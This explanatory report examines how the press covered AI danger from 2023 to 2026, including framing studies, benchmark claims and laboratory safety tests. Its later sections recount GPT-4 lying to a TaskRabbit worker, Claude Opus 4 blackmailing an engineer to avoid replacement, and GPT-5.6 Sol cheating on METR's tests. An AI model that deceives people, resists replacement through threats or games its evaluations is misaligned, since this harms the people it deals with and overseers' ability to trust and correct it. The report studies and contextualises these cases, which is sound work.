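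The researchers use the word "frame" in a linguist's sense, which is narrower than Entman's. A semantic frame is a type of situation that a word brings to mind, together with the roles people and things play in it. In a sentence about artists warning against AI-generated images, for example, "warning" evokes a frame with the artists as speaker and the images as topic. They used software to label such frames in all 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI, then picked 19 frames related to danger, such as warning, being at risk, theft, killing and weapons.

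| Measure | Six months before | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Articles a month | 132 | 842 |
| Articles with a danger-related frame | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Danger sentences in which AI is the source of danger, first coder | 35% | 64% |
| The same, second coder | 31% | 67.5% |
| Danger sentences with a broad or unspecified threat, first coder | 13% | 28% |
| The same, second coder | 16% | 30.5% |
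| Articles mentioning artificial general intelligence | about 1.9% | about 1.9% |

The volume of coverage changed far more than its content. The paper's abstract gives a tenfold rise, but the monthly figures work out at a little over sixfold. The sites published about 50 articles a month with a danger-related frame before the launch and about 377 a month after it. If the share of articles with that frame had stayed at 37.7%, the growth in AI coverage alone would have raised the number to about 317. Someone who read only AI news would therefore have noticed a moderate increase in talk of danger, even though the number of such articles rose more than sevenfold.

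Much of this growth came from sites that had barely covered AI before. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles predate the launch, and coverage on the Indian sites grew roughly tenfold. Coverage at Forbes, which had published the most before the launch, still grew more than sixfold.

The rows about danger sentences come from two coders who read 400 sentences with danger-related frames, half from before the launch and half from after. They recorded AI's role in each, because a sentence with a danger-related word might describe AI protecting people from something else. The coders agreed more than 75% of the time, and both found that the share of sentences in which AI was the source of danger roughly doubled, a change far too large to be explained by the small sample. These shares don't describe AI coverage as a whole, since the coders read only sentences that the software had already connected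 with danger.

The rise came from sentences about specific misuse, such as fraud, abuse and cheating in exams, and from sentences that mentioned "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without explaining what they were. The detailed counts support this. The share of frames about warning tripled and the share about risky situations nearly doubled, but the shares about catastrophe, killing and weapons stayed about the same. The share of articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence (AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people can) did not change either.

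Extinction may still have played a part in the increase. The software could well label a sentence about the "risk of extinction" only as a risk, and some of the unspecified threats may have been vague references to extinction. The data also stop on 31 May 2023, the day after the extinction statement, so they exclude nearly all the coverage of it.

Ryazanov and colleagues' study doesn't establish causes, although they think the increase in volume almost certainly came from ChatGPT. The change in tone is harder to explain because the pause letter, Hinton's departure and Altman's testimony all fall in the same six months as ChatGPT's release, and comparing two six-month blocks cannot separate their effects. The tripling of warnings could have come as much from the people who gave interviews that spring as from ChatGPT.

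Frames about people in charge, such as chief executives, ministers and lawmakers, also grew from 0.6% to 1.1% of everything the software labelled. Ryazanov and colleagues take this as a sign that industry and government had become more prominent in the debate, but they didn't check who made the statements in the articles.

### British headlines, January to May 2023

Roe and Perkins sorted 671 British headlines about AI and chatbots from 1 January to 30 May 2023 by theme. The largest group, "impending danger", had 248 headlines, or 37%. Another 26% explained what the technology was or reported a new product, 13% were about something useful AI could do, and 11% were about errors and misuse. The rest were mostly jokes and experiments, such as a *Telegraph* journalist's week with ChatGPT as a secretary.

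"Impending danger" is a wide category that includes both the *Independent*'s headline about Musk launching a chatbot after warning of "annihilation" and one from the *Daily Mail* about AI putting a quarter of jobs at risk. So the 37% is not the share of British headlines that were about the end of the world. We also can't infer much from it about the articles themselves, because editors write headlines to attract attention.

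The monthly counts are more useful for working out when interest grew.

| Month in 2023 | Headlines |
|---|---|
| January | 38 |
| February | 133 |
| March | 127 |
| April | 178 |
| May | 195 |

The number of headlines rose most in February, when Microsoft and Google announced their own chatbots and before any of the famous warnings. It dipped slightly in March, although the pause letter made news only in the last three days of that month. This suggests that competition between products created the large audience that the warnings later reached. Roe and Perkins do not give monthly figures for each theme, so their study cannot show whether the share of danger headlines rose after the letter.

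They found no clear political divide. The share of danger headlines ranged from 29% at the *Daily Mail* to 50% at the *Daily Star*, but these two papers had the fewest headlines in the sample.

### Did all the press become more alarmed?

The free news sites and British headlines fairly consistently show the press becoming more worried, but studies of prestigious newspapers complicate that picture. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) analysed 208 articles published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. They found that the tone was already cautious before ChatGPT's launch, and that reporters mostly wrote about everyday uses and present effects. They also mention a preprint whose author argues that positive coverage remained dominant afterwards.

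Ryazanov and colleagues excluded subscription papers like these. A plausible explanation for the difference is that popular sites, many of which had hardly covered AI, adopted the wariness of specialist reporters in 2023. *Less hype, more drama* is a University of Manchester summary of research on leading newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil up to September 2023. It says the reporting was also more critical than people had assumed and tended to present the technology as inevitable, which is compatible with either enthusiasm or dread.

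### How much of the coverage was about extinction?

Some of the most memorable coverage of 2023 was about human extinction. In June, *Time* put "The End of Humanity" on its cover, with the letters A and I highlighted in "humanity". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a media researcher who is very critical of groups that warn about existential risk, collected examples in *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, published by Freethink. Many drew large audiences. A *Guardian* journalist said in a post he later deleted that his article on worst-case scenarios had attracted five times as many readers as the companion article on best-case scenarios. The investor Ian Hogarth reported that his essay against the race to "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the *Financial Times* website the day it appeared.

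The larger counts suggest that articles on existential risk were a small part of the total. Allaham and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the harms reported in English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the 16,312 articles that reported any harm, 50.6% covered what they call societal risks, such as job losses and political deception. Legal and rights-related risks, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, appeared in 32.9%. Existential risks appeared in 7.24%, or about 1,180 articles, which is under 3% of the 42,853 articles on AI that they started with.

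These figures are approximate because GPT-4o was only moderately accurate at this task. The researchers therefore reported only the six categories in which it found at least 70% of the cases that human coders had identified, and even in some of those it made many false identifications. But its errors would have to be enormous for existential risk to be about as common as jobs or deception.

Coverage also differed by outlets' political leaning. Right-leaning outlets reported existential risks in 9.1% of their articles about harms, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning ones. In their separate study of six countries, Allaham and colleagues found that when American outlets wrote about failures of AI systems, those on the left tended to describe systems that were not good enough, such as ChatGPT with its crude, easily broken safeguards, while those on the right wrote more about systems becoming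 too powerful, with consequences up to the destruction of humanity. A codebook that recorded both as "AI safety" would not distinguish between these opposite problems.

Counting articles may understate how many people came across the idea of extinction from AI. If the deleted *Guardian* figure is typical, one story about extinction could reach as many readers as five hopeful ones. A database also counts *Time*'s cover as one item, although people who never opened the magazine saw it.

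### How the wording reached officials

When the pause letter made news on 29 March 2023, governments were mostly discussing AI as a matter of ordinary regulation. In its report on the letter, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) noted that Britain had published a plan that day to avoid "heavy-handed legislation which could stifle innovation".

At least one senator did not take the talk of extinction literally. At a hearing on 16 May, Senator Richard Blumenthal read out an old line of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare, and Altman responded by talking about jobs.

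Eight days later, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. Their joint statement listed "existential threats" among the risks discussed, along with disinformation and national security. This was almost a week before the Center for AI Safety published its sentence, so the idea entered the British government's public language through a meeting with laboratory heads.

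Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the sentence to the European Parliament in her annual State of the Union speech on 13 September 2023, attributing it to hundreds of AI developers, academics and experts. She then proposed an international panel on AI like the one on climate change. Sunak also quoted the sentence in a speech on 26 October, but added that people did not need to lose sleep over this risk.

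Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, presents von der Leyen's speech as a turning point. Writing for AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, he argues that policymakers had previously taken "AI risks" to mean proven harms, and that official documents from the United States in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks.

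The way governments discussed AI risk changed in 2023, but they had already addressed the subject. A 2016 White House report discussed fears about superintelligent machines and concluded that these fears should have little influence on current policy. The British government wrote in its 2021 AI strategy that it took the long-term risk from general AI seriously. In 2023, senior leaders began to talk about extinction in major speeches, using words taken from a campaign group.

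Kayser-Bril also describes the sentence as an open letter by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. They signed it, but the Center for AI Safety published it. His mistake gives the executives the same prominence that headline writers gave them on the first day. Von der Leyen attributed the sentence to developers, academics and experts, which was more accurate than his description or the headlines.

The statement's brevity probably helped it spread. A politician could read it aloud in ten seconds without committing to anything, whereas anyone who quoted the pause letter would have had to say whether they supported a pause.

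### The extinction frame in 2024

Official language had begun to soften by the end of 2023. On 1 November, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". This is a grave warning, but catastrophic harm includes events that most of humanity would survive.

Laws and bills in 2024 used narrower terms that a court could apply. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force that August, places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". California legislators passed a bill about "critical harms", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage, but the governor vetoed it in September. Journalists could report on the California bill without mentioning extinction, even though people who feared extinction supported it.

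Weiss-Blatt describes a similar change in public debate, with people coming to see AI more as an opportunity than a threat. She says the groups that had warned about extinction switched to talking about national security and "dual-use" technology, which has both civilian and military uses. She regards this switch as a tactic, but it could equally have happened because the groups had to turn a general worry into specific rules.

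It is less clear how far the press followed. Both studies by Allaham and colleagues cover the 34 months to October 2024, but they combine all the months, so they cannot show whether coverage of existential risk declined after a peak in 2023. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Swedish news, reviews earlier research in which coverage spiked around technical breakthroughs and policy debates. There were unusually many of both in 2023, which is a reason to expect a decline afterwards.

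The frame persisted, however. In May 2024, Nielsen (2024), then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, still saw plenty of sensationalist stories about killer robots, though he thought reporters' reliance on industry sources was the bigger problem. Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics that October, and reporters again asked him about the end of humanity. In December he told the BBC he saw a 10% to 20% chance that AI would cause human extinction within thirty years.

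Governments moved further away from the language of 2023. At the next big summit, in Paris in February 2025, US Vice-President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. A few days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

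## How do benchmark scores become news about AI danger?

Laboratories usually publish benchmark scores with a new model, and a score makes an easy headline because it is short and readers can compare it with human results. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, people most often repeated its score on the bar exam, which most American law graduates must pass before they can practise. OpenAI said GPT-4 had scored in around the top 10% of test-takers.

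### What a score measures

A benchmark score is usually the percentage of tasks that a model completed correctly. A percentile, such as "top 10%", also depends on who else took the test. Both depend on test conditions, including the wording of the questions, the time allowed and the number of attempts. They also depend on the harness, the software around a model that determines which tools it can use and what it remembers from one step to the next. Marking the answers is simple for multiple choice and much harder for essays or mathematical proofs.

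The wording of a prompt can change a model's score a great deal. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice half of the bar exam. It got 70.9% right when he simply asked it to answer each question, and 79.5% when he added detailed instructions and worked examples. He estimated that this would move it from the 64th to the 87th percentile of first-time test takers.

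### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* reported a score of 297 out of 400, well above Arizona's demanding pass mark of 273.

OpenAI gave no source for GPT-4's percentile. Martínez traced its likely origin to a footnote in which the researchers who ran the simulated exam mentioned an unnamed percentile chart from a recent sitting. A figure near 90% matches charts for the February exam in Illinois. But most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than July candidates. Martínez also calculated GPT-4's percentile in other groups of test-takers.

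| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| All first-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

(The last two rows are estimates that assume scores follow a bell curve. Martínez's summary puts the whole-exam figure for people who passed at the 48th percentile, but his results give the 45th.)

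The marking was also less rigorous than in a real exam. Some of the researchers who ran the test marked the essays themselves by comparing them with good answers published by Maryland's examiners. They did not report using an official marking guide or having trained as bar examiners, and at first they knew which essays were GPT-4's. Martínez therefore doubted the essay score. He didn't doubt the multiple-choice score, because he repeated that part and got almost exactly the same result.

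OpenAI's bar exam percentile for GPT-4 was much too high, especially as a comparison with working lawyers. But GPT-4 still passed comfortably, and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had been at about the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates. That improvement was the more important news, and it is still large after the percentile is corrected.

The press reported the correction late. Martínez posted an early version of his paper in May 2023, two months after OpenAI's claim. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* came out after a journal published the paper in March 2024, a year after the claim. So did reports by the technology newsletter Tech Brew (2024) and the New York State Bar Association (Alexander, 2024, *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*). In Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's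 happening*, journalism professor Marisa Porto said follow-up reporting is missing because newsrooms have often moved on to the next product by the time anyone can answer the harder questions.

### Two gold medals at the mathematics olympiad

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours to write proofs for six problems, each worth seven points. Both companies reported five complete solutions, or 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold that year.

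OpenAI announced its result first, on Saturday 19 July. It said its experimental model had worked within the contest's time limits, without the internet or other tools, and that three former medallists had marked the proofs for the company. Google DeepMind waited until Monday, when it could report that the olympiad's own markers had graded its answers.

The companies then argued about the timing of their announcements. Demis Hassabis said Google DeepMind had waited because the organisers wanted experts to verify the results and the students to celebrate first. OpenAI replied that an organiser had asked it only to wait until after the closing ceremony, and that it had done so.

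The more serious difference was in the marking. Both scores were on the gold boundary, so a strict marker could have reduced either medal to silver by taking off one point. Reuters kept this distinction in one headline, reporting that Google had won gold and that OpenAI "also claims" it, but other outlets reported that both companies had won. OpenAI published its proofs, and nobody seems to have found an error serious enough to cost it the medal. Its claim was probably right, but on the day readers had less reason to trust it than Google's.

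That weekend the mathematician Terence Tao warned against comparing olympiad results obtained under different conditions. He suggested that a team of students who would normally miss even a bronze medal might win gold if they had several days, could work together and submitted only their best attempt.

### The ten Erdős problems

Three months later, OpenAI staff made a claim that was discredited within days. Thomas Bloom's website tracks the hundreds of problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left for others to solve. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

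Bloom called the claim that GPT-5 had solved open maths problems "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). On his website, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing solutions in papers by other people. Hassabis called the episode embarrassing, Weil's post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised.

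Sellke's wording was defensible, but Weil's, which differed by only a couple of words, wasn't. One message to Bloom would have been enough to check.

The correction reached readers faster than the bar exam one had, because the correction was itself the news. Most of these outlets seem to have covered the claim only after it had been refuted, and a public quarrel between rival companies is easier to write about than a percentile chart. The corrections had flaws too. The Decoder, an AI news site, misquoted Bloom as writing "misinterpretation", a milder charge than the one he made. In the Bloomberg column *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) wrote that GPT-5 had "simply scraped answers off the internet" and that OpenAI's path to superintelligence looked "ever fuzzier". Bloom, however, thought the model's ability to search the literature was already useful and impressive.

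### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, unfamiliar computer games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, tested the games on members of the public and says people can solve all of them.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) that the official harness was partly responsible for the low score. Scores tripled when the company turned on one setting that kept the model's earlier reasoning and another that condensed long conversations.

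When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the foundation published results from two harnesses. In its Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. These are some of the scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

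| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The scores in the Standard column allow a fair comparison between companies because every model gets the same simple interface. The scores in the other column are closer to what a customer could get from Astra, since any developer can switch on the same features.

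Journalists mistakenly compared scores from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that many outlets had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. The site admitted making the same mistake in its own launch coverage. The fair comparison was between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, a difference the site called an enormous jump.

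Some writers got this right on the day by reporting both results. Buntz (2026), writing for a research trade magazine, used the headline *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. The programmer Simon Willison led with 99.9% on his blog but gave the other score, and the reason for it, in the same sentence. This information was available in the foundation's post.

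The Next Web's headline exaggerates in the opposite direction. OpenAI's two settings only tripled Sol's scores, so a better harness can't explain most of the gap between Sol and Astra.

OpenAI also made the figures harder to follow. According to The Next Web, the draft that journalists received under embargo gave 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3, while the published post gave 99.99%. *Fortune* compared saved copies of the post and found that OpenAI had changed five other figures after publication. One was Astra's rate of made-up answers, which went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. OpenAI said most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. That is a reasonable explanation for small changes, but a reporter who used the post while it showed 2% would have published a rate about half the final figure.

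The Next Web also reported that OpenAI had used the top score to announce the era of artificial general intelligence. ARC Prize wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because its games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and clear goals. That caution was less visible in OpenAI's launch post, which quoted ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt calling Astra the best model the organization had ever tested.

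### METR's time-horizon chart

The best-known chart of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests models for dangerous abilities. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure behind the chart. METR's researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, they fitted a curve showing how its chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a four-hour horizon should therefore succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert four hours.

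The 2025 paper reported that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By April 2026, the *New York Times* was putting the doubling time for recent models at three to four months, in an article that The Star republished as *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026). The article described the chart as a Rorschach test in which optimists, worried safety researchers and chief executives all saw what they expected.

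The hours in a model's horizon describe how long the tasks take a human, but readers often take them for how long the model can work by itself. The *Times* article explains the method correctly, but introduces it as a way to learn how long AI agents "could work before getting stuck". A newsletter, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, called a result of about 16 hours a new "autonomy record". In METR (2026), one of the paper's main authors lists such misreadings and points out that models usually finish these tasks much faster than people do.

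Reporters also tend to quote a single figure where METR gives a very wide range. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The METR author had no idea whether the true value was three and a half hours or six and a half. For the next model, Opus 4.6, the estimate was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) explained in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so there was little evidence of where its ability ended. He concluded that nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real.

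A model's measured horizon also depends on how METR analyses the data. METR (2026) calculated that fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%, and could double the horizons for 80% success. Marking made an even bigger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated, for example by extracting hidden answers. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* that the model's horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted those runs. METR considered none of these figures reliable.

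The horizon also varies greatly between kinds of work. The METR author reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve viewing and using a computer screen. He put one model's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

### Is the chart a forecast?

METR's chart shows past results, but many people extend the line into the future. METR's own 2025 paper did this too, so the reading did not originate with reporters. The paper projected that around 2030, models would be able to do tasks that take a person a month, and its author still counts that date among the project's most important numbers.

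He objects to the further claims people attach to that date. Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, so a one-month horizon at 50% success would not mean that companies could hand over every task shorter than a month. METR's tasks are also self-contained, whereas most projects that last months involve other people. Longer-range forecasts depend heavily on guesses. He noted that changing a single uncertain setting in one well-known model of AI progress moves the arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

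People who present the chart as a warning usually also argue that if models can do very long programming tasks, they may be able to do AI research, and then each model could help build a better one. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. When the *Times* reporter asked METR's researchers how likely such an "intelligence explosion" was to begin in 2026, their answers ranged from under 1% to about 10%. The chart makes it easier to believe that models can do very long programming tasks, but it can't show how likely an intelligence explosion is.

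In November 2026 METR published more direct evidence on that first step in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report on its investigation inside the company. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

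Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), from an Argentine news site, put the doubled speed in its headline, but also gave METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times, described the missing evidence and explained that the index might exaggerate real progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* also gave a confidence interval. A blogger who writes as TheZvi went beyond the measurement of speed that the news articles reported. His *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* took the same report as a sign that full recursive self-improvement might be less than a year away. He thought this would probably kill everyone, though he allowed that the estimates could be wrong.

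Two weeks later METR updated its chart with longer and more open-ended tasks. The title of the post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) began *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and added that these capabilities were getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's headline began *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) and added that models lagged on judgement. The article, based on reporting by MIT Technology Review, said that METR's staff had not found any of the evaluations that models designed for them useful. It also said that newer models were now "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly below" a year earlier.

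The two headlines are compatible, but one could easily worry a reader and the other reassure them. Newsroom America also gave the doubling time on the original chart as four months, while the 2025 paper gave it as seven.

### Rising scores that people dismissed

Distrusting every high score because of these cases would also be a mistake. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. The best model scored about 5% when Epoch launched the set in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026.

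The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch found errors in many FrontierMath problems and published a corrected set in June 2026, with 43 Tier 4 problems instead of 50. The correction makes the exact size of the rise uncertain but can't explain most of it. Even if Astra had failed seven extra problems, it would still have scored above 80%. A better reason for caution is that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to many of its problems, although Epoch withholds some.

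Critics of METR's chart often made sound points about the method but concluded too much from them. In April 2025, people were using the chart to predict that within a year AI would do a reasonable job on most messy mental tasks that take more than an hour. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, replied that the prediction failed even a test based on counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". He was right that METR's data could not support such a broad prediction. But a model's failure at spelling is poor evidence about how quickly it is improving at software, which is what METR was studying.

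*Misplaced panic over AI progress*, published in May 2026, raised a stronger objection. It argued that succeeding half the time is not good enough for most work, and that the chart covers only software. Both points limit what the chart can show about jobs, but neither is a reason to think the trend is false.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* went further and criticised METR's measurements for relying on unrealistic tasks and on times from a small, unrepresentative group of people. These flaws matter a good deal for any one model's horizon but less for the trend. If METR's testers were all twice as slow as typical professionals, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. The METR author reported a colleague's more worrying version of the problem, which is that most of the longest tasks have only estimated times, so METR could be wrong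 about how much progress sped up in 2025.

Sceptics also relied on a 2025 METR experiment in which software developers using AI tools thought they were about 20% faster but were 19% slower. According to the *Times* article, people took this as proof that AI coding was mostly hype. In early 2026, METR estimated that AI tools probably made developers about 20% faster. The first result may well have been correct for the tools of early 2025, but it was out of date within about a year.

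The same happened to the lesson some people took from the Erdős blunder. By July 2026 OpenAI was claiming that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous open problem about networks. ARC Prize was also surprised. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, it had expected even successful models to need far more moves than people. On 96% of levels, Astra, running in the Provider Adapter harness, needed fewer moves than the typical person who completed the level.

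### When does a score become a warning?

No published study seems to have measured how often the press presents benchmark scores as a sign of danger rather than progress. Ryazanov and colleagues counted sentences about danger, and Roe and Perkins sorted headlines by theme, but neither team looked separately at stories about scores. A researcher could measure this fairly easily by collecting articles that report a score and recording whether each writer connects it with a harm and, if so, who suggested the connection.

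The cases here are too few and too famous to replace such a study. In most of them, the press treated the score as an achievement or, once somebody had checked it, as an embarrassment for OpenAI. METR's chart is the clearest exception. It comes from a group that looks for dangerous abilities in AI models and whose researchers are willing to discuss an intelligence explosion with reporters.

The subject of the test probably matters too. A high score in breaking into computers sounds dangerous with almost no explanation, whereas it takes several more steps to make a high mathematics score sound dangerous. Writers still choose how to present a hacking score. On the day of Astra's launch, Willison noted its 100% score on a hacking benchmark and called the model "a beast at security tasks".

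## How do laboratories' own safety tests become news?

Laboratories also test their models for dangerous behaviour, and they publish many of the results in long, technical documents called system cards. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 covered subjects including propaganda, weapons, privacy and hacking, and Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 ran to 120 pages. A reporter needs a story that fits in a paragraph, and the best candidate is often a single episode in which a model did something sinister to a person.

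What a model does in a safety test depends on the conditions, including what the testers told it to do and which options they left open. These conditions take longer to explain than the model's behavior, so they are easy to leave out. Sometimes a reporter or editor cuts them, and sometimes the laboratory never supplied them.

### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose testing team later became METR. The center tested whether GPT-4 could gather money and other resources, copy itself and avoid shutdown without human help. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* reported that the early versions were "ineffective" at this. It stated the finding both before and after a five-point example, which became far better known than the finding.

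In the example, GPT-4 messages a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for small jobs, and asks for help with a CAPTCHA, a visual puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. The worker asks, half joking, whether it is a robot. GPT-4 writes in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it is a robot and should make up an excuse. It tells the worker it has a vision impairment, and the worker sends the answer.

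OpenAI's account left out most of what the testers had done. *The TaskRabbit example*, which the Alignment Research Center published later, reproduces the exchange and explains the center's part in it. The testers had told GPT-4 to hire a person and had given it a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card. They had no browsing tool for it yet, so a researcher typed and clicked for it and described each page in text. The testers also specified the job, setting up an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service, and the worker did it without asking about robots.

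When GPT-4 tried to log in to the new account, it was shown another CAPTCHA and planned to pass it to a copy of itself, which could not have seen the puzzle either. A researcher replaced this plan with a reminder that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The worker solved one and, when a second appeared, asked the famous question about whether GPT-4 was a robot. The second puzzle had expired by the time GPT-4 entered the answer, and the researcher ended the test before GPT-4 had got into the account.

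Melanie Mitchell, the computer scientist who had called the GPT-2 headline overwrought, pointed out how much human help GPT-4 had received, as the blogger thinkingaides recounts in *Modern-day Ghost Stories*. GPT-4 was following an instruction to hire someone, with a researcher at the keyboard, but many readers pictured a program that got stuck, went looking for a human and tricked one.

Even with the correction, GPT-4 still lied to the worker. In the published exchange, nobody tells it to deceive the worker, and it came up with the excuse about its eyesight itself, although the testers had given it a woman's name to use, so it was already posing as a person. A fair summary is that GPT-4 produced a convincing lie when a lie was useful, but was poor at nearly everything else the testers were worried about.

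Reporters had little chance of writing that summary on the first day. A PCMag report, perhaps the best of the early coverage, noted that OpenAI had not disclosed the prompts or said whether human researchers had helped. Vice led with the TaskRabbit worker but also reported that GPT-4 had failed at the larger task. A columnist for TechCentral, a South African site, wrote that the bot had thought of lying "all by itself", which is roughly true of the lie but not of the plan around it.

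Futurism made the opposite mistake, reporting that the testers had prompted GPT-4 to hide that it was a robot, even though it presented the episode as a terrifying case of AI slipping out of human control. The supposed prompt was GPT-4's own reasoning. OpenAI had written that the model reasoned this way "when prompted to reason out loud", and a hurried reader could easily mistake the reasoning for the prompt.

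OpenAI could have prevented much of this with two more sentences in the card. The Alignment Research Center admitted that the excerpt had "received more attention than we anticipated". A few pages earlier, OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 sometimes saved testers several hours of research into nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. That finding is arguably more serious, but it included no conversation for reporters to quote.

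### Claude Opus 4 and the engineer's affair

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. In one test described in the system card, the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company and could read its emails. Some emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace the model, and others implied that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The testers also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

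In a passage that Willison quoted on his blog, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of "rollouts", or test runs, even when the emails said that the replacement shared its values. Anthropic also called such extreme actions "rare and difficult to elicit". The two statements are consistent because the 84% applies only to a scenario in which the model could either blackmail the engineer or accept replacement. When the testers allowed more options, the model strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. The 84% therefore doesn't measure how often the model would attempt blackmail in ordinary use.

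The table uses five reports on the launch to illustrate which of these conditions the press mentioned: the BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*, Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), eWeek's *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced*, an article in PC Gamer, and Nolan's *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (2025) in *Fortune*. These reports are not a representative sample, and five others might give a different picture.

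| Report | Artificial scenario | Rate of blackmail | Other companies' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | Yes, with the two-option limit | "Often" | Yes, an Anthropic researcher says all leading models blackmail |
| Axios | Yes, "fictional emails" | "On multiple occasions" | Only on deception |
| Nolan | Yes, "fictional and highly contrived", with the two-option limit | "Most" scenarios | Only on deception |
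| PC Gamer | Yes, described as a test | 84%, in the headline | On deception, in the headline |
| eWeek | Yes, "fictional engineer" | 84% | Comparison with Anthropic's own earlier models |

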